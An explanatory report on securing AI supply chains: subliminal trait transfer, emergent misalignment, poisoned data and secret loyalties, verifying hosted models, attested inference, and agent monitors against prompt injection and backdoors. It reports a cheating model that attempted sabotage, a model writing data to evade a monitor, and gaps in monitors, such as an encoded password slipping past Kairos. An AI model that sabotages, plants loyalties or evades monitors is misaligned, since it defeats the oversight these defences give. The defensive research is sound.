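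inconsistency = variance across datasets / (average across datasets)²

For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 toward a trait, and by 1, 2 and 6 toward a skill. The inconsistency, which is the variance divided by the square of the average, is about 0.007 for the trait and 0.52 for the skill. The method divides each average by its variance, which gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill. The trait therefore stands out, although its average effect is a third as large.

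In tests on a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the method revealed preferences for animals without being told about them in advance. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. But the method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait, so an engineer has to exaggerate the change and observe the model's behaviour. The method can also miss a trait that appears in only some of the datasets, as a backdoor might.

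Another option is to make traits harder to learn in the first place. Yanagisawa and colleagues' *liminal training* penalises the student for drifting from its base model:

total loss = loss on the teacher's data + λ × distance from the base model's probabilities

The weight of the penalty, λ, is 1 for the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero. With number sequences, the penalty cut the average rise in the teacher's preference from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points. With solutions to maths problems, it cut the rise from 3.3 to 0.9 points, and students still gained 22.2 points on a maths test, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training. The penalty had a larger effect on one Llama model's maths score, which rose 7.3 points less than it did with ordinary training.

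Liminal training failed in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment. The student model still recognised 49 per cent of digits, compared with 55 per cent without the method's penalty, because learning sped up again as the penalty faded. Developers who use the method should therefore test whether it worked on their own models.

### Emergent misalignment and screened data

Subliminal learning gives the student a trait the teacher already has, whereas in *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. In the best-known example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code. Askin and colleagues report that such a model can endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny, none of which appear in the code. Later studies found the same effect in models trained on bad medical and financial advice, and in several model families.

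*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research into why fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it misaligned more generally. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad behaviour develop a similar internal direction that represents general misalignment. This broad change fits the training data better and is more stable than a change confined to one task, so it is easier for a model to learn to behave badly in general than to learn to write insecure code and behave well otherwise.

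Askin and colleagues trained models on harmful responses in 12 combinations of topic and task. Misconduct spread more readily to other topics within the same task than to other tasks. A model trained to tutor people badly in medicine is therefore likely to tutor them badly in finance too, and a developer should test its tutoring in every subject people will use it to learn.

A firm that trains a coding agent with automatic scoring also risks this effect, since the agent may learn to cheat. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on the insecure-code study, describes an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers later used it for safety research on a real codebase, it attempted sabotage.

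Insecure code and bad advice are visible in the data, so a filter could remove them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a case where filtering was not enough. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write fine-tuning examples that would corrupt a small research model and still get past a monitor like the company's own. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, but it could practise against the monitor, which many attackers could not do, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, passing a screen is much weaker evidence that data is safe if the person who wrote the data could test it against the same screen.

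Screening each dataset separately can also miss a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds certain clean data. In one experiment, the share of misaligned answers under a particular prompt was 6.7 per cent after training on the poisoned data alone and 15.7 per cent after training on the mixture. The share under a normal prompt did not change. A firm that bought data from two vendors could therefore test each vendor's data, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoored model, so it has to test a model trained on the final mixture.

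### Whether a model could corrupt its successor

Subliminal learning resembles Thompson's compiler attack in that a person can inspect the material that goes into the new version, find nothing wrong, and still get a faulty result. The resemblance matters more as companies use models to write training data for later models.

However, Thompson's compiler makes a perfect copy of the attack every time, and distillation usually weakens a trait. Askin and colleagues' students that imitated text on everyday requests kept about two-thirds of the teacher's excess misalignment:

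(57.6 − 6.7) / (83.3 − 6.7) ≈ 0.66

If every generation passed on the same share of the excess, about 13 per cent of it would remain after five generations. With maths problems the share is about a quarter, so less than 2 per cent would remain after three generations. These figures are only illustrations, since the share could change from one generation to the next.

A new base model also starts from fresh random weights, whereas subliminal learning works best between models that share the same starting weights. The danger is greater when a developer trains a model further on its own outputs, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking that data especially carefully.

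A closer analogue of Thompson's attack would be a model that recognised when it was helping to train its successor and deliberately passed on its disposition. Banerjee and Aarne consider this possibility in their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), as part of an argument about secret loyalties. To create such a loyalty, an attacker, most likely a state or an insider, poisons a model's training data so that the model favours a particular party, the *principal*. A simple model might only give biased answers or respond to a trigger. A more capable one could decide for itself when to help the principal and when to behave normally, and pass its loyalty to later models through the data it writes.

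The argument depends on several assumptions. Banerjee and Aarne say current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker, but expect that models may soon acquire them. They are unsure whether poisoning public data gives an attacker enough control to create such a loyalty, so the attacker may need access to a company's private data. Their argument about successors also requires a loyalty to survive transfer through data, though a plan to serve someone's interests is much more complicated than a preference for owls.

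Some parts of this argument have experimental support, and others are still predictions.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A trait can pass through filtered data between models with the same base | Repeated experiments, on models with up to 14 billion weights |
| A trait can pass between models with different bases | Some experiments, under narrower conditions |
| Someone can train a secret loyalty into an open-weight model | Small demonstrations |
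| A model can hide a broad loyalty and choose when to act on it | A prediction about more capable models |
| A loyal model can pass its loyalty through several generations | A prediction |

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the research behind the small demonstrations as proof that such loyalties can already evade auditors who only send queries. It also mentions a commercial model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour shows what a loyalty might look like in practice, but a model could acquire it without anyone planting it.

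### The defenders' advantages

Dave Banerjee's May 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* examines the same threat. For a loyalty to cause a catastrophe, the attacker must be able to train it into the model as intended, and the model must be able to hide it and have the ability and opportunity to act on it. Banerjee expects the danger to begin when models can carry out AI research on their own, because a secretly loyal model could then influence its successors without further help from the attacker.

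Emergent misalignment could make the attacker's job harder. Someone who tried to train a subtle loyalty to one government might produce a model that openly supported authoritarian governments in general, which testers would notice. However, Banerjee cites two studies in which loyalties stayed as narrow as the researchers intended. An attacker who acts partway through training must also ensure that the loyalty survives the remaining training.

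Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident, for five reasons:

- Defenders can carry out the attack themselves and look for signs that it leaves in a model. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since the attack may leave no usable signs.
- An attacker would probably direct an AI researcher to do the work, so the instructions would appear in chat logs. But Banerjee also worries most about company leaders and states, and leaders may be able to bypass monitoring.
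- One attacker is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so models from different companies can check one another.
- Catching one loyal model may identify the attacker and prevent another attempt. Removing one accidentally misaligned model does not remove the cause. This advantage is weaker against states, which are hard to prosecute or keep out of a network.
- The list of likely principals is short. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority ones, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes everyone with access to training systems. Auditors can test for loyalty to each.

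The argument for cross-checking assumes that the companies' models are independent. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 were not, and a student model can inherit a trait from a teacher model at another company. Banerjee also thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, which would leave no equally capable model to check its models.

Testing for named principals is more promising because it turns an open-ended search into a list of questions. However, the low success rates in *AuditBench*, whose hidden behaviours included a secret loyalty, are a reason for caution.

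### Choosing a teacher, keeping records and testing the student

The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher from another model family, built on a different base model. The teacher then plays the role of the unrelated compiler in Wheeler's method, except that nobody can compare the two results bit by bit. But distillation often works better when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher's, which this precaution rules out. It also cannot help a developer who wants to train a model on its own outputs, and traits have sometimes passed between families.

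A developer who trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs should record which model and version produced each example, and the system prompt used. Without this record, a developer who hears of a fault in one model may be unable to tell which other models learned from it, because comparing weights cannot reveal a student's teacher. If the student wrote the text and a teacher only scored it, the record should still name the teacher.

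The developer can then test the student for the teacher's known faults. It should put the same questions to the teacher, the student's original model and the finished student, focusing on the tasks where the teacher did worst. Detecting a small change requires many questions. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 8 per cent in some bad behaviour, the developer would need about 1,050 answers each from the original model and the finished student.

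Test results can also depend on the system prompt and the checkpoint. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which an inherited trait disappeared when testers used a different system prompt from the one used in training, so the developer should test with both the training prompt and the product's prompt. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that traits can appear and fade during training, so a good result from an earlier checkpoint does not guarantee the same result for the version the developer releases.

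If the student has picked up visible misconduct, retraining may remove it. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, and all three training methods reduced misconduct almost to the original model's level. They did not test whether this removes backdoors, which often survive clean training.

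## Checking which model a remote service runs

A test of a model's behaviour applies only to the weights that were tested. When another company hosts the model, the developer also needs evidence that the host is using those weights to serve the developer's customers. The software firm in the example has only its contract and the model name in each response, which the host's own software fills in.

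To check which model a remote service runs, a customer has to look for patterns across many responses or get evidence from the machine that produces them. The text of a single response isn't enough, because one model can answer the same question in different ways and different models can give the same answer. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because the system prompt can tell it to give any name.

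A host can change what the customer receives in several ways:

- It can send some or all requests to a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one.
- It can run a compressed copy.
- It can put its own instructions ahead of the customer's. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. They found that 44 per cent departed from the model's official chat template, some by adding hidden prompts.
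- It can change settings, for instance by giving the model less room to reason before it answers.
- It can replace the model with a newer version under the same name, a silent update.

Some of these changes are harmless, so a customer needs a standard for what counts as the right service. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, propose one that applies to every request *x*:

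D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

M*(x) is the set of possible answers from the model the customer paid for, with their probabilities. S(x) is the same for the service's answers, and D measures the difference between the two. The limit ε allows small differences, such as those from rounding. The standard also requires the bill to match the published price for the tokens used.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

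Some people cannot buy a model from its developer because it costs too much or the developer does not sell in their country. Unofficial resellers offer access through their own accounts, usually without disclosing where they send the requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they compared 24 endpoints, eight models on each of three popular resellers, with the official services.

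The researchers' main identity test, LLMmap, sends a set of questions to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but less closely than the official service did. When the researchers tried LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, it wrongly flagged those running the advertised model 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 such endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches.

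A failed test doesn't always mean that the customer got a cheaper model. One reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The matches can also be wrong. Two resellers' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition maths test. Such a small model should have done much worse, so either the match was mistaken or the resellers were not using the same model for every request.

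Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in accuracy, even though it passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. It answered 83.82 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service and about 37 per cent through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm the cause from outside, but they suggest that the resellers may have used the real model and reduced or turned off its reasoning to save money.

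For this reason, they distinguish a change in behaviour from the substitution of another model. A change in accuracy, speed or refusals shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but not why. They report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. They treat such a match as support rather than proof, and draw no conclusion about the reseller's intent. They measured only three resellers and no official cloud platforms, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14 resellers and is no guide to the official platforms.

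Paying more did not help. The price a reseller charged, relative to the official price, did not predict how much accuracy its customers lost.

### Scoring returned text

An auditor who has the weights of the claimed model can use them to judge the host's answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed such a test for hosts that secretly send only a fraction of requests to another model. It works as follows:

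1. The auditor sends the host 200 ordinary requests and collects one answer to each.
2. The auditor's own copy of the model calculates how probable it finds each token of each answer. The *surprise* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprise.
3. For each answer, the auditor compares the total surprise with what the model would expect if it had written the text itself:

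   z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the expected surprise is 40, the standard deviation is 5 and the actual surprise is 58, then z is 3.6.
4. The auditor adjusts the copy's temperature, the setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens, until the z scores average about zero. This accounts for an honest host's choice of settings, which tends to shift all the scores together.
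5. The auditor counts the answers whose z is still above 3, and flags the host if there are too many.

To set limits on the number of untypical answers, the researchers ran the real model under 16 to 19 settings that an honest host might use. The limits ranged from five to eight out of 200 answers. The host charged less than $0.16 for an audit, and scoring the answers took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

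The test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type.

Close relatives of the claimed model were harder to detect. In one case, the substitute was the model's previous release, writing long answers with default settings, and the test flagged it at most 7 per cent of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. Copies compressed to four bits nearly always passed when their answers were short. Mei and colleagues also found that the test flagged one host in most audits because the host added its own system prompt, which it had documented. Customers of a closed model cannot use the test.

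### Comparing choices of tools

Wang and colleagues' test, AgentProv, checks which model an agent runs on by looking at the tools it chooses instead of the text it writes. The test offers the model several tools that would do a job equally well, such as three calendar programs with different names. Models consistently prefer some of these tools to others. The auditor runs 20 of these scenarios 50 times each on the host's service and on a trusted reference, then compares how often each tool was chosen.

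Suppose the reference model picks three calendar tools in 70, 20 and 10 per cent of runs, and the host's model picks them in 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The squared distance between the two patterns is

(0.7 − 0.4)² + (0.2 − 0.4)² + (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.14

To find out whether the distance between the two sets of results could arise by chance, the auditor mixes them, splits them at random and recalculates the distance, 1,000 times. AgentProv flags the host if the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the recalculated ones. The reference can be the developer's official service, so the test also works on resellers of closed models.

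AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs that could be formed from 36 open models, and never flagged a model as different from itself. Two older text-based tests also distinguished all 630 pairs, but they raised more false alarms when the researchers added system prompts without changing the models' weights. Across five models with three different prompts each, AgentProv wrongly flagged one of the 15 cases (7 per cent), while the older tests flagged ten and eight. With only 15 cases, AgentProv's actual rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 32 per cent.

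A host can evade AgentProv by substituting another model for only some requests. When the real model answered half of the requests, the mixture passed the test in both cases tried. A host that recognised the test scenarios could also send only those to the real model, so auditors need to keep some scenarios private and replace them regularly.

### How much an alarm proves

Even a test that catches every cheat can produce mostly false alarms if few hosts cheat. Suppose an auditor runs AgentProv on 1,000 hosts, all of which add their own prompt, and 5 per cent of them have substituted another model. The test catches all 50 cheats. At a 7 per cent false-alarm rate, it also flags about 67 of the 950 honest hosts. The share of alarms that are right is

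50 / (50 + 66.5) ≈ 0.43

or 43 per cent. If 30 per cent of hosts cheated, the share would rise to about 86 per cent. Nobody has measured the real figure across all hosts, but an alarm about an anonymous reseller is more likely to be right than one about a company with a reputation to protect.

Repeating the test would do little to separate the two groups, because an added prompt that caused a false alarm the first time will probably cause another. Looking for the prompt is more useful. Wang and colleagues compared the number of input tokens that each host reported with their own count for the same messages. If a host consistently reports more, it is probably adding text, and the customer can ask what the text is.

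### Silent updates

A firm can check whether a hosted model has changed by recording the host's responses to a fixed set of requests when it finishes its safety tests, then sending the same requests later and comparing the responses statistically. This requires no reference copy, so it also works for closed models. A difference means the firm's test results may be out of date, but the method cannot show that the host was running the right model at the start.

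A service like Cursor's Composer can change several times a day, so checking it once a year would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat a few identity checks daily or every few thousand requests.

All these tests look for differences in ordinary behaviour, so they could easily miss a backdoored copy of the same model. Customers who have tested the original weights thoroughly face the greatest danger, because their results would not apply to the copy.

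Checking is easier if the host cooperates. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an auditor trains an adapter that puts a hidden statistical pattern into the summaries of a model's reasoning, so that the auditor can recognise the model from its summaries. However, a host could use the right model for the summary and another for the answer.

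### Attested inference

A host can offer stronger evidence by running the model on the kind of attested hardware that can also vouch for a training run. The closed area inside it is called a *trusted execution environment*, and its signed statement an *attestation*. For language models, the protected area has to include the graphics processors as well as the main one. A customer can then check the model in five steps:

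1. When the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the firmware, operating system and other software that it loads. These hashes are the *measurement*.
2. The software loads the weights from disk later, so the measurement has to cover them in another way. Tinfoil (2026), a hosting company, splits the model's files into blocks of four kilobytes and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of hashes until only one is left, the *root hash*, which it puts in the start-up settings that the hardware measures. The operating system checks every block against the root hash as it reads it, and refuses any block that does not match.
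3. The customer sends a random number. The machine returns a signed report containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that belongs to the machine. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
4. The customer's program checks that the signature traces back to keys that the chip makers built into the hardware. It also checks that debugging is off, that the measurement matches the published software, and that the root hash matches the expected model.
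5. The customer uses the machine's public key to confirm that later responses come from the same machine. In services that also protect privacy, the customer encrypts requests so that only the software inside the protected area can read them.

For an open model, anyone can compute the root hash from the public files. The firm in the example could compute it from the volunteer's compressed copy, the consultancy's adapter and the settings it has approved. Comparing the two root hashes would expose a backdoored copy that the statistical tests missed.

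These measures slow a running model only modestly. Tinfoil reports that checking every block makes a model take about 80 per cent longer to load, but does not slow it down afterwards. Allen and colleagues cite measurements in which encrypting data passed between processors slowed a model with eight billion weights by less than 7 per cent, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

Customers of a closed model cannot compute its root hash, but they can see whether the hash has changed, which would reveal a silent update to the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor's program tests the secret weights on a protected machine and issues a certificate that links the test scores to the weights' hash. The customer can then confirm that the service is running the weights that produced those scores.

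An accurate attestation, like a valid signature, does not show that the model is safe. If the volunteer had planted a backdoor in the compressed copy, an honest host would still correctly attest to running that copy.

### What the customer still has to trust

Attestation removes much of the host's ability to lie, but the customer must then trust the chip makers to have designed the hardware correctly and to protect their signing keys. The customer must also trust the firmware and all the measured software.

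Allen and colleagues point out that designers built these environments to resist hostile software, including a hostile operating system, but not someone with physical access to the machine. The customer therefore has to check the report and also judge who can enter the data centre.

Two incidents in November 2026 involved weaknesses of other kinds. The security researcher HD Moore uncovered the first by putting fake secrets into prompts, sending them to AI hosts and watching for anyone who used them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter disconnected three hosts as a result, apparently including Phala, which offers only protected hosting. The server that leaked the prompts was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attack also used Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the protection did not cover.

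*Is private inference real yet?*, a set of verdicts on such services, had reported a similar weakness months earlier, in May. It noted that Phala's models on the RedPill service ran on development versions of the system software that let the operator log in remotely, and that no check by the customer could fix this.

At NEAR AI, the fault was in the measured software. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a flaw in the company's proxy to reach an administrative function of SGLang, the program that served the models. NEAR AI had not set a password for that function, and the attacker used it to run malicious code inside the protected area. The function normally updates the model's weights, which suggests a gap in the identity check too, because checking every block read from disk does not cover weights that the program accepts over the network.

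The customer could have read the software and its settings before the attack. Volunteers had read them and reported in August that SGLang's control functions needed no password, but they missed the flaw in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, which was done in 2025 and covered a single component.

### Who offers it in 2026

The hosts that promote attestation most strongly are small. They include Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Phala. The reseller Venice passes requests to NEAR AI and Phala. According to Miller, such hosts handle at most 0.5 per cent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day.

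Larger companies have also begun to offer protected hosting, mainly to keep customers' data private. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, says that Apple, Google and Meta use such systems in their own products. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere added the protection to its hosting product in September and plans to publish the software so that auditors can examine it. OpenAI began testing a similar service on 25 November. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as an early version for a small group of customers, with no published price.

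These systems differ in how much an outsider can check. Microsoft's Azure has a service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Google's system is harder to assess because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program, so outsiders have nothing to compare a measurement with, according to *OpenPcc* (2026). *OpenPcc* also describes Anthropic's published work on the subject as a high-level design without a working implementation.

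A buyer who cares about the model's identity therefore has to ask whether the attestation covers the weights, the adapter and the system prompt, or only the software around them. If the attestation omits any of these, the buyer cannot add them. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers needed the host's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest host.

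## Limiting what the model can do if it is compromised

Attestation can show that a host runs the agreed weights, but those weights may still contain a backdoor that no test has found and fine-tuning has not removed. A developer can guard against this by assuming that the model is hostile, as Anderson did with users' programs, and building the rest of the system so that the model cannot break the most important rules. In the example firm, a comment in a code file might still trigger the backdoor, but the command to upload the password file would fail.

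### Whether the model belongs in the trusted base

Dehghantanha counts the model's weights and system prompt as trusted components, along with the software that runs an agent's tools and the store of passwords. Several designers of agent monitors leave the model out of their lists of trusted components. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) count only the monitor, the host machine and the layer that isolates the agent. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) count the software that intercepts actions, tracks where information came from and applies the policy. Zhang's longer list in *Agent libOS* (2026) includes the operating system and the person who approves requests, but excludes the model's output.

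The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Dehghantanha also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before it runs. Dehghantanha lists everything that could do serious harm, while Hempel and colleagues list only what their guarantee depends on. That guarantee, which holds whatever the weights contain, is that nothing the agent does takes effect outside its isolated environment until the monitor releases it. None of these designs guarantees that the agent's code is free of hidden flaws, so the weights stay in the trusted base for that property, as they did for the completeness of the hospital's notes. The example firm should give leaked secrets and flawed code separate rows in its inventory, because a monitor can do much to prevent leaks but little to prevent flaws.

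A system that leaves the model out of the base may still have to trust the company that hosts it. Hempel and colleagues let the isolated agent contact a model hosted elsewhere, and assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Their monitor decrypts and logs the traffic to the provider but lets all of it through, including any code or passwords the agent has read and passed to the model. A dishonest or hacked host could therefore copy the firm's secrets without making the agent do anything unusual. It could also steer the agent from moment to moment by writing the model's responses itself, although the monitor would still check the agent's other actions.

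Running the model inside the isolated environment removes this assumption, and attested hosting weakens it. The firm can also keep its most valuable secrets away from the model. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) includes a policy that stops any file labelled secret from entering the agent's context, the text the model works from. A host that sees only the context would not see those files, but it would still see ordinary source code.

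### Checking every outgoing action

Most of these designs defend against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. A backdoor can cause the same harmful actions, so a monitor that checks actions may stop both.

Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result, and links it to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The monitor follows the links back from the email and blocks it if the recipient is external and both untrusted text and sensitive data influenced the email. The agent could still send the email if it had read only the supplier's document.

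In a small trial, an instruction in the prompt not to leak data failed to stop any of five attacks, while FORGE stopped all five in each of three configurations. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

FORGE's guarantee requires the monitor to intercept every relevant action. That is hard to ensure for a coding agent, which can write a script and run it. Hempel and colleagues note that FORGE does not cover the effects of shell commands. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects more broadly to safeguards that run in the same process as the agent, because they may inspect a tool's inputs but miss what another program does after the tool starts it. The paper argues for its own design, but the objection follows from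 Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor.

Hempel and colleagues put their monitor, Kairos, outside the agent's environment:

1. The agent runs in a small virtual machine whose only exits are its files, its network connection and the user's terminal. A tool call and a script cross this boundary in the same way.
2. The monitor refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids, such as deleting a project's history.
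3. It checks whether the values that steer the action, such as a web address, come from a trusted source like the user's request. It also checks whether the destination may receive any sensitive data involved. If both checks pass, it releases the action.
4. Otherwise it holds the action. File changes go into a temporary copy, and some network requests wait while the agent receives a stand-in reply. A request whose real answer the agent needs gets an immediate decision.
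5. The agent carries on. Before a held action becomes irreversible, a person or another model reviews the record and decides whether to release it.

Waiting to judge an action can reveal its purpose. Suppose a web guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves changes. Legitimate projects use such scripts, so the monitor holds the change rather than rejecting it. When the agent later saves its work, the script tries to send out a private key, and the monitor blocks the request. The reviewer can now see what the script does and discards it.

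With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos's monitor cut attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. The agent completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks with the monitor and 82.7 per cent without it. When the monitor refused every action it would otherwise have held, attack success was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. But under attack, the monitor reduced completion of open-ended tasks from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent. In another test, attackers who rewrote their instructions over six rounds succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases. All these tests used simulated tools, so they measured the monitor's decisions but not the strength of the virtual machine.

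Kairos recognises sensitive data by matching text. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent does not disguise the data, which is reasonable for an honest model following injected instructions but not for a hostile one. If a backdoored model encoded a password before putting it in a request, Kairos would not recognise the password. It would still hold a request to an unknown address, but it could release one to an approved site where the attacker could read the result.

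Sistla and colleagues' monitor, Tether, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's calls to the operating system. It uses these calls, rather than matching text, to work out which files could have influenced which others. If a program reads a secret file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as secret too, whatever it contains. For example, if an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential list of servers over it and then repeats the same upload command, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

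The tests of Tether simulate a compromised model more closely than AgentDojo does, because the agents were deliberately pursuing a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 honest runs, or 4.7 per cent. At that rate, a firm running 1,000 honest tasks a week would have about 47 interruptions. Seventeen of the false alarms came from reading protected files, for instance when a search command opened every file on the machine.

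These results probably overstate how well the policy works, because Sistla and colleagues refined it by running it on traces from the benchmarks. They also excluded runs in which the agent used databases or background programs. Tether cannot yet follow the effects of these in detail, though stricter rules could block their use altogether. A further 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other involved behaviour that a monitor could judge only by understanding the content.

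### Separating planning from reading

Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. One writes a program from the user's request without seeing any outside data. The other reads that data and extracts values for the program but cannot change its steps. A separate policy limits where each value can go.

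This works poorly when the right steps depend on what the agent reads. A user might ask an agent to deal with a caterer's email, which contains an invoice and several requests. *Trident* (2026) describes a design for such tasks with three models:

1. The policy writer sees the user's request and the administrator's permanent rules, and writes narrower rules for the task. It never sees the email.
2. The planner chooses each action but cannot read the email either. It asks questions with a fixed set of answers, such as which of three approved suppliers sent the invoice.
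3. The data reader reads the email and answers. It has no tools. If an answer is free text, the planner receives only a label for it, which it can pass to a tool without seeing the text.
4. An ordinary program checks every action against the rules. It can pay up to $5,000 to an account in the company's supplier records, but not to an account number that appears only in the email.

Trident also limits how much information the planner can receive from untrusted text. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit of a budget, and a choice among eight possibilities uses three. If the budgets total *b* bits, an attacker who controls the text can produce at most 2ᵇ different sequences of visible actions, with everything else held fixed. This limit is loose in practice, since 24 bits, near the low end of what typical runs used, allow about 17 million sequences. Even a single bit can select a harmful action that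 the rules permit. The budgets did not constrain the main experiments, so the other protections produced those results.

On a new test in which the plan depends on untrusted content, attacks on an unprotected GPT-4.1 agent succeeded in 68.1 per cent of runs. With Trident, 4.1 per cent succeeded if the user approved every request, and none succeeded if a careful user rejected the requests that showed the attacker's action. With Trident, the agent completed 54.2 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 20.2 per cent without protection and 9.8 per cent with CaMeL.

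The AgentDojo results below are for agents running on GPT-4.1. Palumbo and colleagues' test is not directly comparable with the others because their baseline already included a prompt defence that repeated the user's request.

| Design and test | Attack success, without and with the defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
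| Kairos (Hempel and colleagues) | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| CaMeL, as tested by Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| Trident (*Trident*) | 34.1% → 0.1% | 82.5% → 68.0% |
| CaMeL, as tested in *Trident* | 34.1% → 0.0% | 82.5% → 42.3% |

None of these tests used a backdoored model, and *Trident* explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot alter the weights. Separation would still help against some backdoors, because a trigger hidden in an email would reach the data reader, which cannot act, and not the planner. But a trigger that was a date or a phrase in the user's own request could reach the planner. Each experiment also used the same model as planner, data reader and policy writer, so a backdoor in its weights would have been present in all three.

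The administrator's permanent rules would still limit a compromised planner. However, when those rules allow an action and all the action's inputs come from trusted sources, Trident does not ask the user about it. This avoids needless interruptions when the planner is sound, but a backdoored planner could use it to take any harmful action the rules allow. The design also suits office tasks better than programming, since a model has to read a program's code to fix it.

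### Limiting permissions

The permanent rules therefore need to be narrow. In Zhang's Agent libOS, an agent needs a *capability* for each resource it uses. This is a record of what the agent may do with the resource, for how long and how many times. An agent can pass a capability to another agent but cannot widen it. It may write a new tool, but the tool can use only the permissions the agent already has. The operator can also cap the permissions for a task, and the cap applies even if the agent's capabilities are broader.

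In Zhang's tests, the full system completed all 33 tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases. A separate evaluation with real models covered only 42 runs, and Zhang does not present the results as general rates.

Limits on use can have unexpected effects. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The system searches its permissions in order and uses the first that fits:

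- Permission 1 allows one deletion of B.
- Permission 2 allows one deletion of A.

The agent can delete A and then B. Suppose an administrator widens permission 1 to cover either file, which seems to give the agent more freedom. Deleting A now uses up permission 1, and permission 2 covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B afterwards, which is a legitimate task. It can also now delete A twice, which was forbidden.

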